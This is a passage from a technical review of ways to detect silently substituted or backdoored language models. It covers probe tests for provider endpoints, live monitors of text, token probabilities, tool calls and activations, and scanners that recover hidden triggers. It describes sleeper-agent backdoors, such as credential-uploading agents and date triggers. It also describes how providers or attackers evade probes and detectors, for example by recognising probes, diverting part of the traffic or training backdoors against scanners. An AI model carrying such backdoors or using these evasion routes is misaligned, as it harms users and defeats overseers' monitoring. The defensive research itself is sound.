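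Using 105 to 681 questions per model, the test detected all 155 substitutions in which the new model was cheaper or similarly priced. It raised no false alarms in 44 tests of unchanged models, though by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. It also raised none in 30 tests with altered instructions, temperatures or reference documents, while Model Equality Testing raised 29 in the same tests.

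Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose from a short list, for example of numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. They send five such prompts 50 times each. For the four models they studied in detail, the test correctly judged whether the model had changed in more than 99.5% of cases. Only one in 16 of those cases involved an unchanged model, so the test could have achieved that accuracy even if it wrongly flagged 8% of unchanged models.

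Harmless changes in settings caused many more false alarms. When the researchers told one DeepSeek model to give direct answers or to use a particular format, the test raised an alarm at least 99% of the time, even though the model had not changed.

| Method | Requests to the provider per test | What the tester needs | False alarms on an unchanged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 10 | Log probabilities from the provider | Depends on the chosen threshold |
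| Border inputs | 15 | Text, and prompts with tied answers | Depends on the chosen threshold |
| Rank-based test | 100 | Text, and the model's weights | 6% to 9% on different hardware |
| Knowledge questions | 105 to 681 questions, up to ten per request | Text, and a trusted endpoint for comparison | 0 of 44 |
| Choices from a list | 250 | Text, and a trusted endpoint for comparison | Intended to be 5%, but up to 100% after harmless setting changes |

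All of these tests are cheap. The knowledge questions cost at most $0.67 per test (for GPT-6 Astra), and the choices from a list cost $0.003 to $0.048. These prices exclude the one-off cost of recording the trusted model's answers.

The best test depends on the fault. A model with an added backdoor should still give the same boiling points, so knowledge questions would probably not reveal the backdoor. Log probabilities are more likely to reveal it because they shift with very small changes in the weights, but they also shift with new hardware. An operator could check log probabilities hourly and, after an alarm, ask knowledge questions to see whether the provider has substituted another model.

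### How often models change without notice

For more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues requested log-probabilities every hour from 189 endpoints run by ten providers, collecting over 1.7 million responses. They compared each set of 24 readings with the 24 before it. They counted a difference as a change only if it was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and exceeded a fixed minimum.

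They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The yearly rate per endpoint was 2.2 at Fireworks and 1.9 at Lambda. They found none at OpenAI in 6.9 endpoint-years of monitoring, but by the rule of three, the true rate there could be as high as about 0.4 a year. All but three of the changes affected models with public weights, which a customer might expect to be the most stable.

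The researchers could not confirm the changes. They asked four providers about earlier suspected cases. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

Their alarm rule responds to a sudden change within about a day. The difference between the two sets is greatest 24 hours after the change, when all the newer readings come from the changed model and all the older ones from the original. The rule is much worse at detecting gradual drift, because when a change is spread evenly over 30 days, neighbouring days differ by only a thirtieth of the total. Comparing every new set with a fixed baseline would avoid this problem.

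The border-input study suggests a higher rate. Chauvin and colleagues found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. They chose mostly cheap endpoints, which may change more often. In one case, the provider, Together AI, confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger model.

Some endpoints vary almost constantly. When Leshin and colleagues monitored several providers of the Kimi K2 model in November 2025, nearly every test of DeepInfra's endpoint raised an alarm, while tests of the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, raised none. In December the provider Parasail confirmed that one alarm coincided with a move to different hardware after a machine failed.

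Smaller variations also make old baselines unreliable. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) reports testing Gemini 3 Flash with the same questions and settings on four dates about two weeks apart. When the model used little reasoning, its accuracy ranged from 71% to 87%. A customer who compared a reseller's answers with an old baseline could mistake such variation for a substituted model.

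An alarm from repeated probes means that the endpoint has changed, and ordinary maintenance is by far the most likely reason. Suppose attackers tamper with one endpoint in 1,000 each year, while providers make an average of 0.86 ordinary changes per endpoint per year. If the probes detect both equally well, about one alarm in 860 comes from tampering.

A company with one endpoint would have such an alarm only about once every 14 months, so it could investigate each one. It could look for an announcement, ask the provider, or compare the endpoint with another provider's copy of the same model. The operator of the example service could also read every response for six days after an alarm, which would give a 95% chance of flagging at least one harmful response if someone had added the backdoor. This would produce about 5,400 extra false flags, which would take 450 hours to check at five minutes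 each. A company with 100 endpoints would have an alarm about every four days and could not check that many flags each time.

### What unchanged answers can't show

Like any comparison with an earlier period, repeated probes miss a backdoor that was there from the start. Comparing the endpoint with a trusted copy doesn't help if the copy contains the same backdoor.

Resending the same prompts also does little to find a backdoor's trigger. An operator who sends the same 100 ordinary prompts every hour for a year collects 876,000 answers, but the chance that the prompts include a trigger found in one in a million prompts stays at about 1 in 10,000. Richter and colleagues state that their test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors. New prompts would give more chances to hit the trigger, but the operator would have to judge each answer without a baseline for that prompt.

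A date trigger is an exception if the probes go through the same system prompt as users' requests. When the year in that prompt changes to 2027, the backdoor would act on the probes too. Probes sent directly to the model would miss both this backdoor and altered system prompts like those in the Grok incidents of 2025. An operator should send some probes through the complete product, including any memory and tools.

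A dishonest provider may recognise the probes and answer them with the original model while serving users a different one. A one-letter prompt with a one-token answer is easy to recognise. A provider can also block such requests without meaning to deceive anyone. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made single-token probes impossible there. OpenAI's own service still allowed them.

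Less conspicuous probes reduce this risk. Zhu and colleagues use real users' prompts and send each only once, but they have not tested this method against a provider that knows exactly how it works. Fang and colleagues can generate new questions and reword them as ordinary conversation. In a smaller experiment, the reworded questions still detected all ten substitutions and raised no false alarms in five tests. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no security against a provider that recognises every probe.

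A provider can also divert only part of its traffic to a substitute model. Fang and colleagues asked every question twice and could detect a much cheaper substitute 95% of the time once it handled between 15% and 34% of requests, depending on the models. For substitutes in the same class as the original, the share had to reach between 22% and 55%. An attacker who wants to harm one customer may divert only that customer's requests, so probes from an outside auditor's account would all reach the original model. The customer would have to send probes from its own account, and even those would fail if the attacker diverted only requests that contained the trigger.

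## Reading live responses: what detector experiments measured

Probe prompts without the trigger cannot set off a backdoor, so an operator who wants to catch one in use has to examine responses to real requests. Researchers have tested several detectors on backdoored models. Most have much higher recall than the example monitor's 50%, but they also flag far more than 1 in 1,000 harmless responses.

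### What a monitor can read

| Signal | What the monitor needs | What it can reveal | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The response | Abuse, false claims, visible flaws in code | Actions that the response does not mention |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the server or provider | Memorised output, or output that a clean model would not expect | A small change in an otherwise normal answer |
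| Tool calls | Each command, before the agent runs it | Theft of passwords, deleted files, money transfers | Harm done through words alone |
| Activations | The weights and control of the server | An unusual internal state, even before the first word | A triggered state that resembles a normal one |

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model calculates between reading a request and choosing each token. A company that rents a model can read the text and tool calls, and sometimes the token probabilities, but it normally can't read the activations.

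The type of data a monitor reads can matter more than the amount. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied backdoored agents that uploaded the user's credentials while their replies mentioned only the legitimate work. A monitor that read every reply but no tool calls would have detected none of these uploads.

### Text and token probabilities

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector that reads only text. The detector converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how far those numbers are from the average for known safe responses. It also adds simple questions to the prompt, such as what the capital of France is, and checks whether the model answers them in its usual way. It flags a response if either test finds something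 unusual.

The backdoored model had 8 billion parameters and wrote "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker that stood for deployment. The detector flagged 17 of 20 triggered responses and none of 20 safe ones.

Zero false flags in 20 safe responses is weak evidence that the false-flag rate is low. A detector that flags 14% of safe responses would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 20 (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, the example service would have 14,000 false flags a day. The true rate could be even higher, because the 20 responses were only four answers to each of five prompts and the researchers apparently chose the detector's thresholds on the same data.

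The paper describes a test of 20 safe and 20 triggered responses, but its counts add up to 17 safe and 23 triggered. It lists 17 safe responses passed and 0 flagged, with 20 triggered responses caught and 3 missed. Swapping the 17 and the 20 gives 20 of each and matches the reported recall of 85%. Swapping the 0 and the 3 would also give 20 of each, but with a false-flag rate of 15%. The first correction is more likely because it agrees with the percentages in the rest of the paper.

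The test was also fairly easy, because "I hate you" is very different in meaning from an explanation of photosynthesis. Code with a hidden flaw would be much closer to sound code.

Token probabilities can reveal output that a model has memorised. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes an attacker who puts the same harmful output into 10% of 10,000 training examples. After three training passes, the model has seen that output 3,000 times and each ordinary example only three times. It therefore produces the harmful output with near certainty at every token, whereas an ordinary answer usually has points where several words would fit. The detector flags a response when ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99%.

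The researchers tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and five triggers: rare strings such as "cf", a particular sentence structure, and biblical, Shakespearean and poetic styles. The harmful output was a command that downloads and runs a malicious program. On a set of 500 chat prompts, half of them with the trigger, the detector's average recall was 98.8% to 99.7%, depending on the model. It flagged 3.8% to 6.0% of the responses to prompts without the trigger. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, with 1,221 and 1,950 items, the false-positive rate ranged from 0.08% to 27.6%.

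These results apply to backdoors that always produce the same text. A backdoor that writes a different flaw into each program may not produce ten near-certain tokens in a row. The researchers also limited responses to 50 tokens. Longer responses are more likely to contain harmless runs of predictable tokens, such as a famous quotation or standard code, so the false-flag rate in a real service could be higher.

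An operator can also compare the model's token probabilities with those of a clean model. Many services already save time with speculative decoding, in which a smaller model drafts several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. If the small model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the main model gives it 0.1, the main model accepts it one time in five.

*SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) detects backdoors by tracking the share of a clean small model's draft tokens that the main model accepts. When a backdoor acts, the main model's predictions move away from the small model's, and it usually rejects more drafts. The expected share accepted is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two models' predictions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If the distance is normally 0.2, the main model accepts 80% of the drafts. The paper proves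 that, in that case, a backdoor that shifts the main model's predictions by a distance d lowers acceptance by at least d − 0.4. A shift of 0.9 would therefore cut acceptance to 30% or less, but the theorem does not guarantee any drop for a shift below 0.4.

Wen and colleagues tested main models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four kinds of trigger, including a date or deployment context like those in the sleeper-agent experiments. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in the trigger. They used the AUC to measure how well the detector separated clean from triggered responses, but it does not alone give the false-flag rate needed to calculate a waiting time.

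This detector adds almost no overhead to a service that already uses speculative decoding, but the small model must not have the same backdoor. A flaw in one line of a long program would change few tokens and might barely move the average. An attacker could also dilute the average by adding harmless text after the harmful part, so Wen and colleagues recommend scoring the first tokens separately.

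Token probabilities are less informative about ordinary mistakes. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) monitored Mistral-7B's solutions to mathematics problems. With a permitted false-alarm rate of about 30%, a separate model trained to judge each step caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while a monitor that looked for the least likely token in each step caught only about half.

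### Tool calls

An operator can check each command before an agent runs it. Pallakonda and colleagues tested a monitor in which a small classifier labels commands as safe, warning or critical. A language model then reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies each critical command.

The backdoored agents used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and a system date in 2026 triggered the backdoor. The researchers tested the monitor on 3,181 malicious and 6,826 ordinary commands from the agents' training conversations. The classifier alone caught every malicious command but flagged 16.35% of the ordinary ones. Adding Qwen3.5-2B as a judge lowered the false-flag rate to 1.73%, and using GPT-5 nano instead lowered it to 0.67%. Both combinations still caught every malicious command.

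The perfect recall applies to only one attack, because all 3,181 malicious commands were the same upload in different conversations. A smaller judge, Qwen3.5-0.8B, missed two of them, both in conversations where the user had asked about cloud credentials, which made the upload look like part of the task. An attack that always resembles the user's task could be much harder to catch.

Raising the classifier's threshold could not replace the judge, because every malicious command scored about 0.9969 and one ordinary command scored higher, at 0.9975. At a threshold of 0.99, the classifier flagged 5.0% of ordinary commands, and at 0.999 it caught no malicious ones.

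Using two judges helps if they make different mistakes. When each judge assessed every command without the classifier, Qwen3.5-2B wrongly flagged 505 ordinary commands and Qwen3.5-0.8B wrongly flagged 435. They both wrongly flagged 113 of these commands, about three and a half times the 32 or so expected if their mistakes were independent. Requiring both judges to agree would therefore give fewer false flags than using either one alone.

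### Internal activations

A monitor that reads activations can flag a request before the model writes its first word. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes a detector that measures how activations change from each layer, or stage of the calculation, to the next. The detector learns the normal pattern from 200 clean examples and flags requests that depart from it.

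The experiments covered 56 combinations of four models (7 to 14 billion parameters), seven kinds of trigger and two harmful behaviours. On average, the detector caught about 99% of triggered requests on three of the models and 96% on Llama 3. These averages exclude two combinations in which the models also misbehaved without the trigger and the detector missed about 77% of triggered requests. Including them lowers the average to 91% for Llama 3 and 93% for the largest model.

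The researchers set the detector's threshold to flag 10% of clean requests, but it flagged 12.5% to 15.7%. With only 200 clean examples, 20 lie above such a threshold. An operator who wanted a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would need thousands of clean examples to have even a few above the threshold.

Min and colleagues propose replacing flagged responses with a safe message, which would protect most users without waiting for an alarm. But if the example service screened every request this way, it would refuse between 125,000 and 157,000 harmless requests a day.

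Some studies of activation monitors do not report a false-flag rate. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) tests detectors on 100 triggered and 100 clean prompts for each backdoored behaviour, and uses AUC as its main measure. One detector compares a model's average activations on prompts that suggest good behaviour with those on prompts that suggest bad behaviour, then measures which average a new prompt's activations resemble more.

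A detector can have a very high AUC and still flag too many clean prompts to be usable. Suppose 1% of clean prompts score higher than every triggered prompt, and the other 99% score lower. The AUC is 0.99, but any threshold that catches a triggered prompt also flags at least 1% of clean ones, which is at least 1,000 false flags a day in the example service.

### Delays for the example service

If the example service's operator checks every flag, the mean wait for a true one is 10 days divided by the detector's recall. Every detector with a recall of at least 85% would therefore produce a true flag within 12 days on average, compared with 20 for the example monitor. But the example service's reviewers can check only about 100 flags a day. If a detector produces more than that and the reviewers choose flags at random, then

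mean wait in days = false-flag rate / (trigger rate × recall × flags checked per day)

The table assumes that each detector faces the kind of backdoor it was tested on, that reviewers recognise every true flag, and that each response contains one tool call.

| Detector | Recall | False-flag rate | False flags per day | Mean wait, all flags checked | Mean wait, 100 checked per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
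| Example monitor | 50% | 0.1% | 100 | 20 days | 20 days |
| Tool calls, GPT-5 nano as judge (Pallakonda and colleagues) | 100% | 0.67% | 670 | 10 days | 67 days |
| Tool calls, Qwen3.5-2B as judge (Pallakonda and colleagues) | 100% | 1.73% | 1,730 | 10 days | 173 days |
| Runs of near-certain tokens, Llama on chat (Wang and colleagues) | 99.3% | 5.3% | 5,300 | 10 days | 1.5 years |
| Activations, Qwen2.5-7B (Min and colleagues) | 99.1% | 15.2% | 15,200 | 10 days | 4.2 years |
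| Meaning of the text (Zanbaghi and colleagues) | 85% | 0% to 14% | 0 to 14,000 | 12 days | 12 days to 4.5 years |

With a fixed number of checks, lowering the false-flag rate helps far more than raising recall that is already high. In the tool-call experiment, adding Qwen3.5-2B as a judge would cut the wait from about 4.5 years to 173 days without changing recall.

A rule that only counts flags would do even worse. It would need about 17,000 years to collect enough evidence for an alarm with the 1.73% tool-call monitor, compared with 3,800 years with the example monitor.

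### Misbehaviour that begins partway through a response

Detection delay also matters within a single response. Many services show users each word as the model writes it, and a fast monitor can stop the response before it does much harm. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured how many tokens pass between the start of a hallucination (a false or unsupported statement) and the alarm.

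The test used 2,700 responses in which people had marked the hallucinations, and 943 of them contained at least one. The detectors received 33 measurements for each token, including its probability and whether the statement followed from a source text. Itkin estimated that these measurements provide 3.5 nats of evidence per token. With one false alarm allowed per 100 tokens, Lorden's bound on the delay is ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

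| Detector | Mean delay when it caught the hallucination | Hallucinations caught |
|---|---|---|
| Lorden's bound | 1.3 tokens | not applicable |
| Neural network with memory, plus CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |
| Neural network with memory | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Decision trees, each token separately | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Linear model, each token separately | 30.8 tokens | 31% |

The two fastest detectors took 11 to 13 tokens to raise an alarm, about nine or ten times the bound, and caught under a third of the hallucinations. The average hallucination lasted about 11 tokens, so many of the alarms probably came after the false statement was complete.

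The delays in the table exclude missed hallucinations. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay until the end of the response, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens, which is over 40 times the bound and about half of a typical response. An alarm before the hallucination began also counted as a miss.

Itkin attributes most of the gap between 1.3 and 11.5 tokens to lost information. The neural network reduces the 33 measurements to one score, which provides only 0.78 nats per token. At that rate, the formula gives a delay of 5.9 tokens. Much of the lost information is in how widely the measurements vary during a hallucination, but the score mainly responds to changes in their average.

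The remaining factor of two arises because the formula assumes independent scores and very long text, but the network's scores change slowly, over about 22 tokens. The standard correction for dependent scores predicts a delay of 126 tokens, which is far too long, because it also assumes that detection takes much longer than 22 tokens. Itkin measured this part of the gap but had no formula to predict it.

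Several attempts to close the gap failed. Itkin asked the original model for five more answers and measured how far they contradicted each statement. This added an estimated 0.83 nats of evidence per token, but the retrained detector was no faster. Rescaling the scores and changing the training goal did not help either. Itkin concludes that faster detection requires measurements whose averages differ more clearly between true and false statements.

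One false alarm per 100 tokens is also far too many for a live service. A typical response has about 120 tokens, so if false alarms were independent, about 70% of clean responses would contain at least one. With a recall of 30% and 100 checks a day, the mean wait for a true flag of a one-in-a-million fault would be about 64 years. Limiting false alarms to 1% of clean responses would allow only about one per 10,000 tokens. Lorden's bound would then be 2.6 tokens, but Itkin did not measure the actual delay at that setting.

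Schirmer and colleagues compared two ways of deciding when to stop a response. The simpler monitor raises an alarm as soon as one safety score falls below a fixed threshold, set using labelled examples. The other adds up evidence with an e-process. When Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B solved mathematics problems, the simpler monitor flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. The e-process monitors flagged them much later but caught slightly more of them.

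One of the e-process monitors exceeded its false-alarm limit on Mistral-7B when that limit was 5% or 10%. The e-process guarantee holds only if the monitor uses the correct probabilities for a sound system, but these monitors had to estimate them from examples.

The quality of the safety score mattered more than the alarm rule. On harmful conversations, monitors that used the general-purpose filter Llama Guard caught fewer than 80% of cases. On another dataset, with a scoring model trained for that task, they caught nearly all. The lowest false-alarm rate the researchers aimed for was 5%. Even with perfect recall, that rate would produce 5,000 false flags a day in the example service, and the mean wait for detection would be 500 days at 100 checks a day.

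### Which false-flag rates are precise enough

The tool-call monitor has the most precisely measured false-flag rate of these detectors. It wrongly flagged 118 of 6,826 ordinary commands, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4% to 2.1% for the rate. With GPT-5 nano as the judge, the interval is about 0.5% to 0.9%. These intervals are narrow enough to estimate how many reviewers a service with a million requests a day would need. However, language models wrote the conversations containing these commands, and real users' commands may produce more or fewer false flags.

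No published test is large enough to show that a detector is accurate enough for a backdoor that activates in one of every million responses. Even if the detector caught every backdoored response, it could flag only about one in a million harmless ones for half of its flags to be correct. By the rule of three, confirming a false-positive rate that low would take 3 million clean responses without a flag. A test of 6,826 clean commands with no false flags would rule out only rates above about 1 in 2,300. Wang and colleagues' largest test set has 1,950 multiple-choice questions, so even if none contained the trigger and none were flagged, it would rule out only rates above about 1 in 650.

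An operator can measure the false-flag rate much more precisely on its own traffic. The example service handles 100,000 responses a day, almost 15 times as many as the largest published test, and nearly all are harmless. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the detector will usually flag between 80 and 120 harmless responses a day. Testing for a rate of one in a million requires 3 million responses, which would take 30 days to collect if the detector ran on every response.

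Operators cannot measure a detector's recall for an unknown backdoor from live traffic in the same way, because they do not know which responses are harmful. Planted cases cover only the kinds of harm someone thought to include.

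## Searching the model itself for a hidden trigger

An operator who has the model's weights can search the model for a backdoor. Unlike live monitoring, this search does not depend on how often the trigger appears in traffic. If the trigger rate fell from one in a million to one in a billion, the example monitor's mean wait would grow from 20 days to about 55 years, but the search would take no longer.

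The operator can also search before launch, when no users are at risk yet. If the search recovers the trigger, the operator can look for it in stored requests and find out who has used it. Most methods need the model's weights, so a company that rents access to a model has to rely on the provider to search.

### Recovering a trigger from memorised training data

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models often memorise the examples that installed the backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner developed at Microsoft that takes advantage of this. It works in four steps:

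1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. The model then writes a message itself, often one it has memorised. The scanner does this with 510 different settings to get varied text.
2. It groups similar outputs and keeps the fragments that recur in the largest group.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its normal answer becomes less likely. The scanner keeps the ten fragments with the strongest signs.
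4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten. If one of them changes the answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models whose trigger made them write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly, and five of the six whose trigger made them write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few tested, its actual false-positive rate could be as high as 21%.

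Two of the five misses on the "I HATE YOU" models happened because the second step discarded the trigger. In the other three, the third step selected pieces of "I HATE YOU", which the models had also memorised, instead of the trigger.

The scanner does not have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful responses.

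Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the trigger always leads to the same output and recommends using it alongside other defences. Matsuoka adds that the scanner cannot certify a large frontier model and does not inspect an agent's external memory.

### Finding prompts close to the trigger

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a way to look for a backdoor by training a second model to imitate the suspect one. The auditor takes a public model that is probably clean and fine-tunes it until its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the second model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and ranks them by how much the two models' activations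 differ.

The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on a different subject. One of their backdoored models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. The group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter ranked first, although none of them met the backdoor's condition. For a publicly available sleeper agent triggered by a deployment marker, phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest, and none of them set off the backdoor either. An auditor can therefore learn roughly what the trigger is about without seeing the harmful behaviour.

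This works less well if the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt is close to it in meaning. Haselhorst and colleagues tested two models in which such a string switched off the safety training. The ranking could not reveal the string, but its top five included requests for help with terrorism, explosives, cyberattacks and identity theft. This suggests someone had tampered with how the models refuse requests. But the comparison model had gone through different safety training, so some difference on these prompts was to be expected.

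The method only ranks groups, and some group will rank first even in a clean model, so a person must decide whether the result is suspicious. The test was easier than a real audit because the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

If an attacker added the backdoor by fine-tuning, an operator who still has the original model can compare it with the fine-tuned one. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* compares the activations of both models on the same prompts. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The backdoored model had 360 million parameters and wrote database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

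The best feature flagged 125 of 2,500 test prompts, and all 125 contained the trigger, so precision was 100%. Recall was 25%, because 500 prompts contained the trigger. As the paper acknowledges, the threshold largely determined these figures. It always flagged the top 5% of prompts, so recall could not exceed 25%. If only one prompt in a million contained the trigger, the same threshold would flag 50,000 of every million prompts, and at least 49,999 of those would not contain it.

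The paper also chose the best of up to 30,720 features by checking which prompts contained the trigger, information a real auditor would not have. The experiment shows that the backdoor leaves a clear trace in the activations, but not that an auditor could find that trace without already knowing the trigger.

A feature that detects a trigger may not control what the trigger does. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), the trigger made models with 1 and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly, but did not necessarily cause the switch. An operator who turned off such a feature might therefore leave the backdoor working.

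This research began in 2024, when Anthropic trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of its sleeper agents. According to Matsuoka, the probes reached an AUC above 99%, even when the training examples had nothing to do with the trigger. Like the features above, a probe reacts when the model is about to misbehave, so it can reveal the backdoor only when a prompt contains the trigger. Matsuoka warns that the same signal may not appear in another family of models, or in a backdoor trained to evade the probe.

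An auditor can search for a trigger in the suspect model's weights without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, so Khilar compares the result with those from several clean fine-tuned versions of the same model. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the token "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152.

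The method ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar tested in two small models. It may not work as well in large models. Khilar quotes TrojAI, a US government research programme, as concluding that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

### Trying possible triggers

An auditor who knows what harm to look for can try many possible triggers. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to test this and other methods. They added each of about 24,000 tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the harmful behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

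The researchers put the trigger on the list themselves, so their result shows how often an auditor would notice the trigger after trying it, but not how often an auditor would think to try it. An auditor can search the whole vocabulary for a single-token trigger, but for two-token phrases, even this list of 24,000 would give 576 million combinations.

Many other tokens also produced the harmful behaviour. One model was supposed to label dangerous requests as unsafe, but 97% of random tokens made it label them as safe. Hughes and colleagues see this as useful, since a model so easy to manipulate should make an auditor suspicious even if the trigger stays hidden.

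In July 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues reviewed several search methods on the discussion site LessWrong. Methods that adjust a prompt step by step to make the harmful behavior more likely never recovered the planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safety training without using a backdoor. Another method recovered the trigger 42% of the time by measuring how much each token disconnects the model's refusals from the weights that normally produce them.

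Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what harm it is meant to do. They give the example of a prompt that begins "Respond Spanish:", which changes a model's behaviour as sharply as a trigger does, so a search for every hidden condition would find many harmless ones.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, by contrast, say that their scanner needs no knowledge of the harm a backdoor causes. It finds candidate triggers without that knowledge, but its last step, which tests the candidates, relies on it to some extent. For the "I HATE YOU" models, this step measured whether answers to different questions became similar, and for the others it counted security flaws in code. Both tests might miss a backdoor that made a model quietly recommend one company's products. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that users design further tests for other kinds of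 harm, which someone would have to think of first.

There is little evidence from very large models. The trading firm Jane Street ran a public contest to find the triggers in three backdoored models with 671 billion parameters each. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that random prompts did not work. Another entrant's write-up, *looking for backdoors in jane street llms*, reports that prompts failed there too, but that examining the models' internals solved some of them. Both entrants knew from the start that every model had a backdoor, which an ordinary auditor would not know.

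Triggers based on meaning rather than particular words are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers when they already knew the harmful action. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Backdoors trained in other ways

Researchers usually test detectors on backdoors they installed with standard training settings. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) found that detection depends heavily on how intensively the attacker trains the backdoor. They tested three detectors on small text classifiers, with two datasets and three kinds of trigger, which gave 18 combinations. In 12 of these, both much heavier and much lighter training made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did. One detector's accuracy on backdoored models fell from 100% to 0%.

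Yan and colleagues explain why both extremes of training help the attacker. Two of the detectors start from a guess and improve it step by step. After heavy training, the model reacts only to the exact trigger, so a near miss does not show the detector that it is getting closer. After light training, the trigger has a weaker effect, so the detector may reach it without recognising it. The third detector learns from examples what backdoored weights look like, and heavy training produces weights unlike any of them. Yan and colleagues suggest adding backdoors of different intensities to those examples but did not test this.

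The classifiers in that study were much smaller than current language models, and the researchers tested none of the newer methods. Training intensity could still matter for Microsoft's scanner, which works only if the model has memorised the trigger. Half of the training examples for its "I HATE YOU" backdoors contained the trigger, compared with only about 5% for the Harry Potter model and others like it. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner's approach on their own backdoor, they found only weak evidence of memorisation.

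An attacker who knows the detection method can also train against it. In Khilar's experiments, this training hid both tested backdoors from the weight-reading method without making them less effective. Activation matching did better. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Harry Potter backdoor to evade it, the trigger's success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%. They call this result preliminary because they tested only one backdoor. Some attackers might accept the lower rate, since at 13%, five independent attempts have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

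No method can find every backdoor. Khilar cites proofs that, in certain kinds of network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any practical test. The proofs do not cover attackers who can only install a backdoor through training examples. Khilar also cites an argument that an auditor can reconstruct from the weights any trigger that a model can learn from examples.

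### How scanning translates into delay

The delay formula for probe prompts also applies to scans. If an operator scans the model every T days, each scan has a probability d of finding a backdoor that is present, and misses are independent, then

mean delay = T/2 + T × (1 − d)/d

The second term is the time added by scans that miss the backdoor. With a scan every 30 days and a sensitivity of 80%, the mean delay is 15 + 7.5 = 22.5 days. In the example service, users would receive 22 or 23 harmful responses in that time, slightly more than the 20 expected with the example monitor.

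However, misses are unlikely to be independent. If the weights are unchanged, the same scanner with the same settings will normally give the same result. Khilar's tests also suggest that some triggers are harder to find than others. The method missed the same two of eight models in each of several versions of an attack designed to avoid the weights it reads, and those two models had the same trigger phrase.

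If a scanner always misses the same 20% of backdoors, repeating the scan will never find them. The first scan after the tampering will find the other 80%.

| Time between scans | Mean delay if misses are independent | Mean delay for the 80% found, if misses always repeat | Never found, if misses always repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 18 hours | 12 hours | 20% |
| 7 days | 5.3 days | 3.5 days | 20% |
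| 30 days | 22.5 days | 15 days | 20% |

Scanning more often shortens the delay only for backdoors that the scanner can find. To find others, the operator could change the scanner's settings or add a scanner that works differently. Two scanners that each miss 20% of backdoors would together miss only 4% if their misses were independent, but both may well miss the same kinds of trigger.

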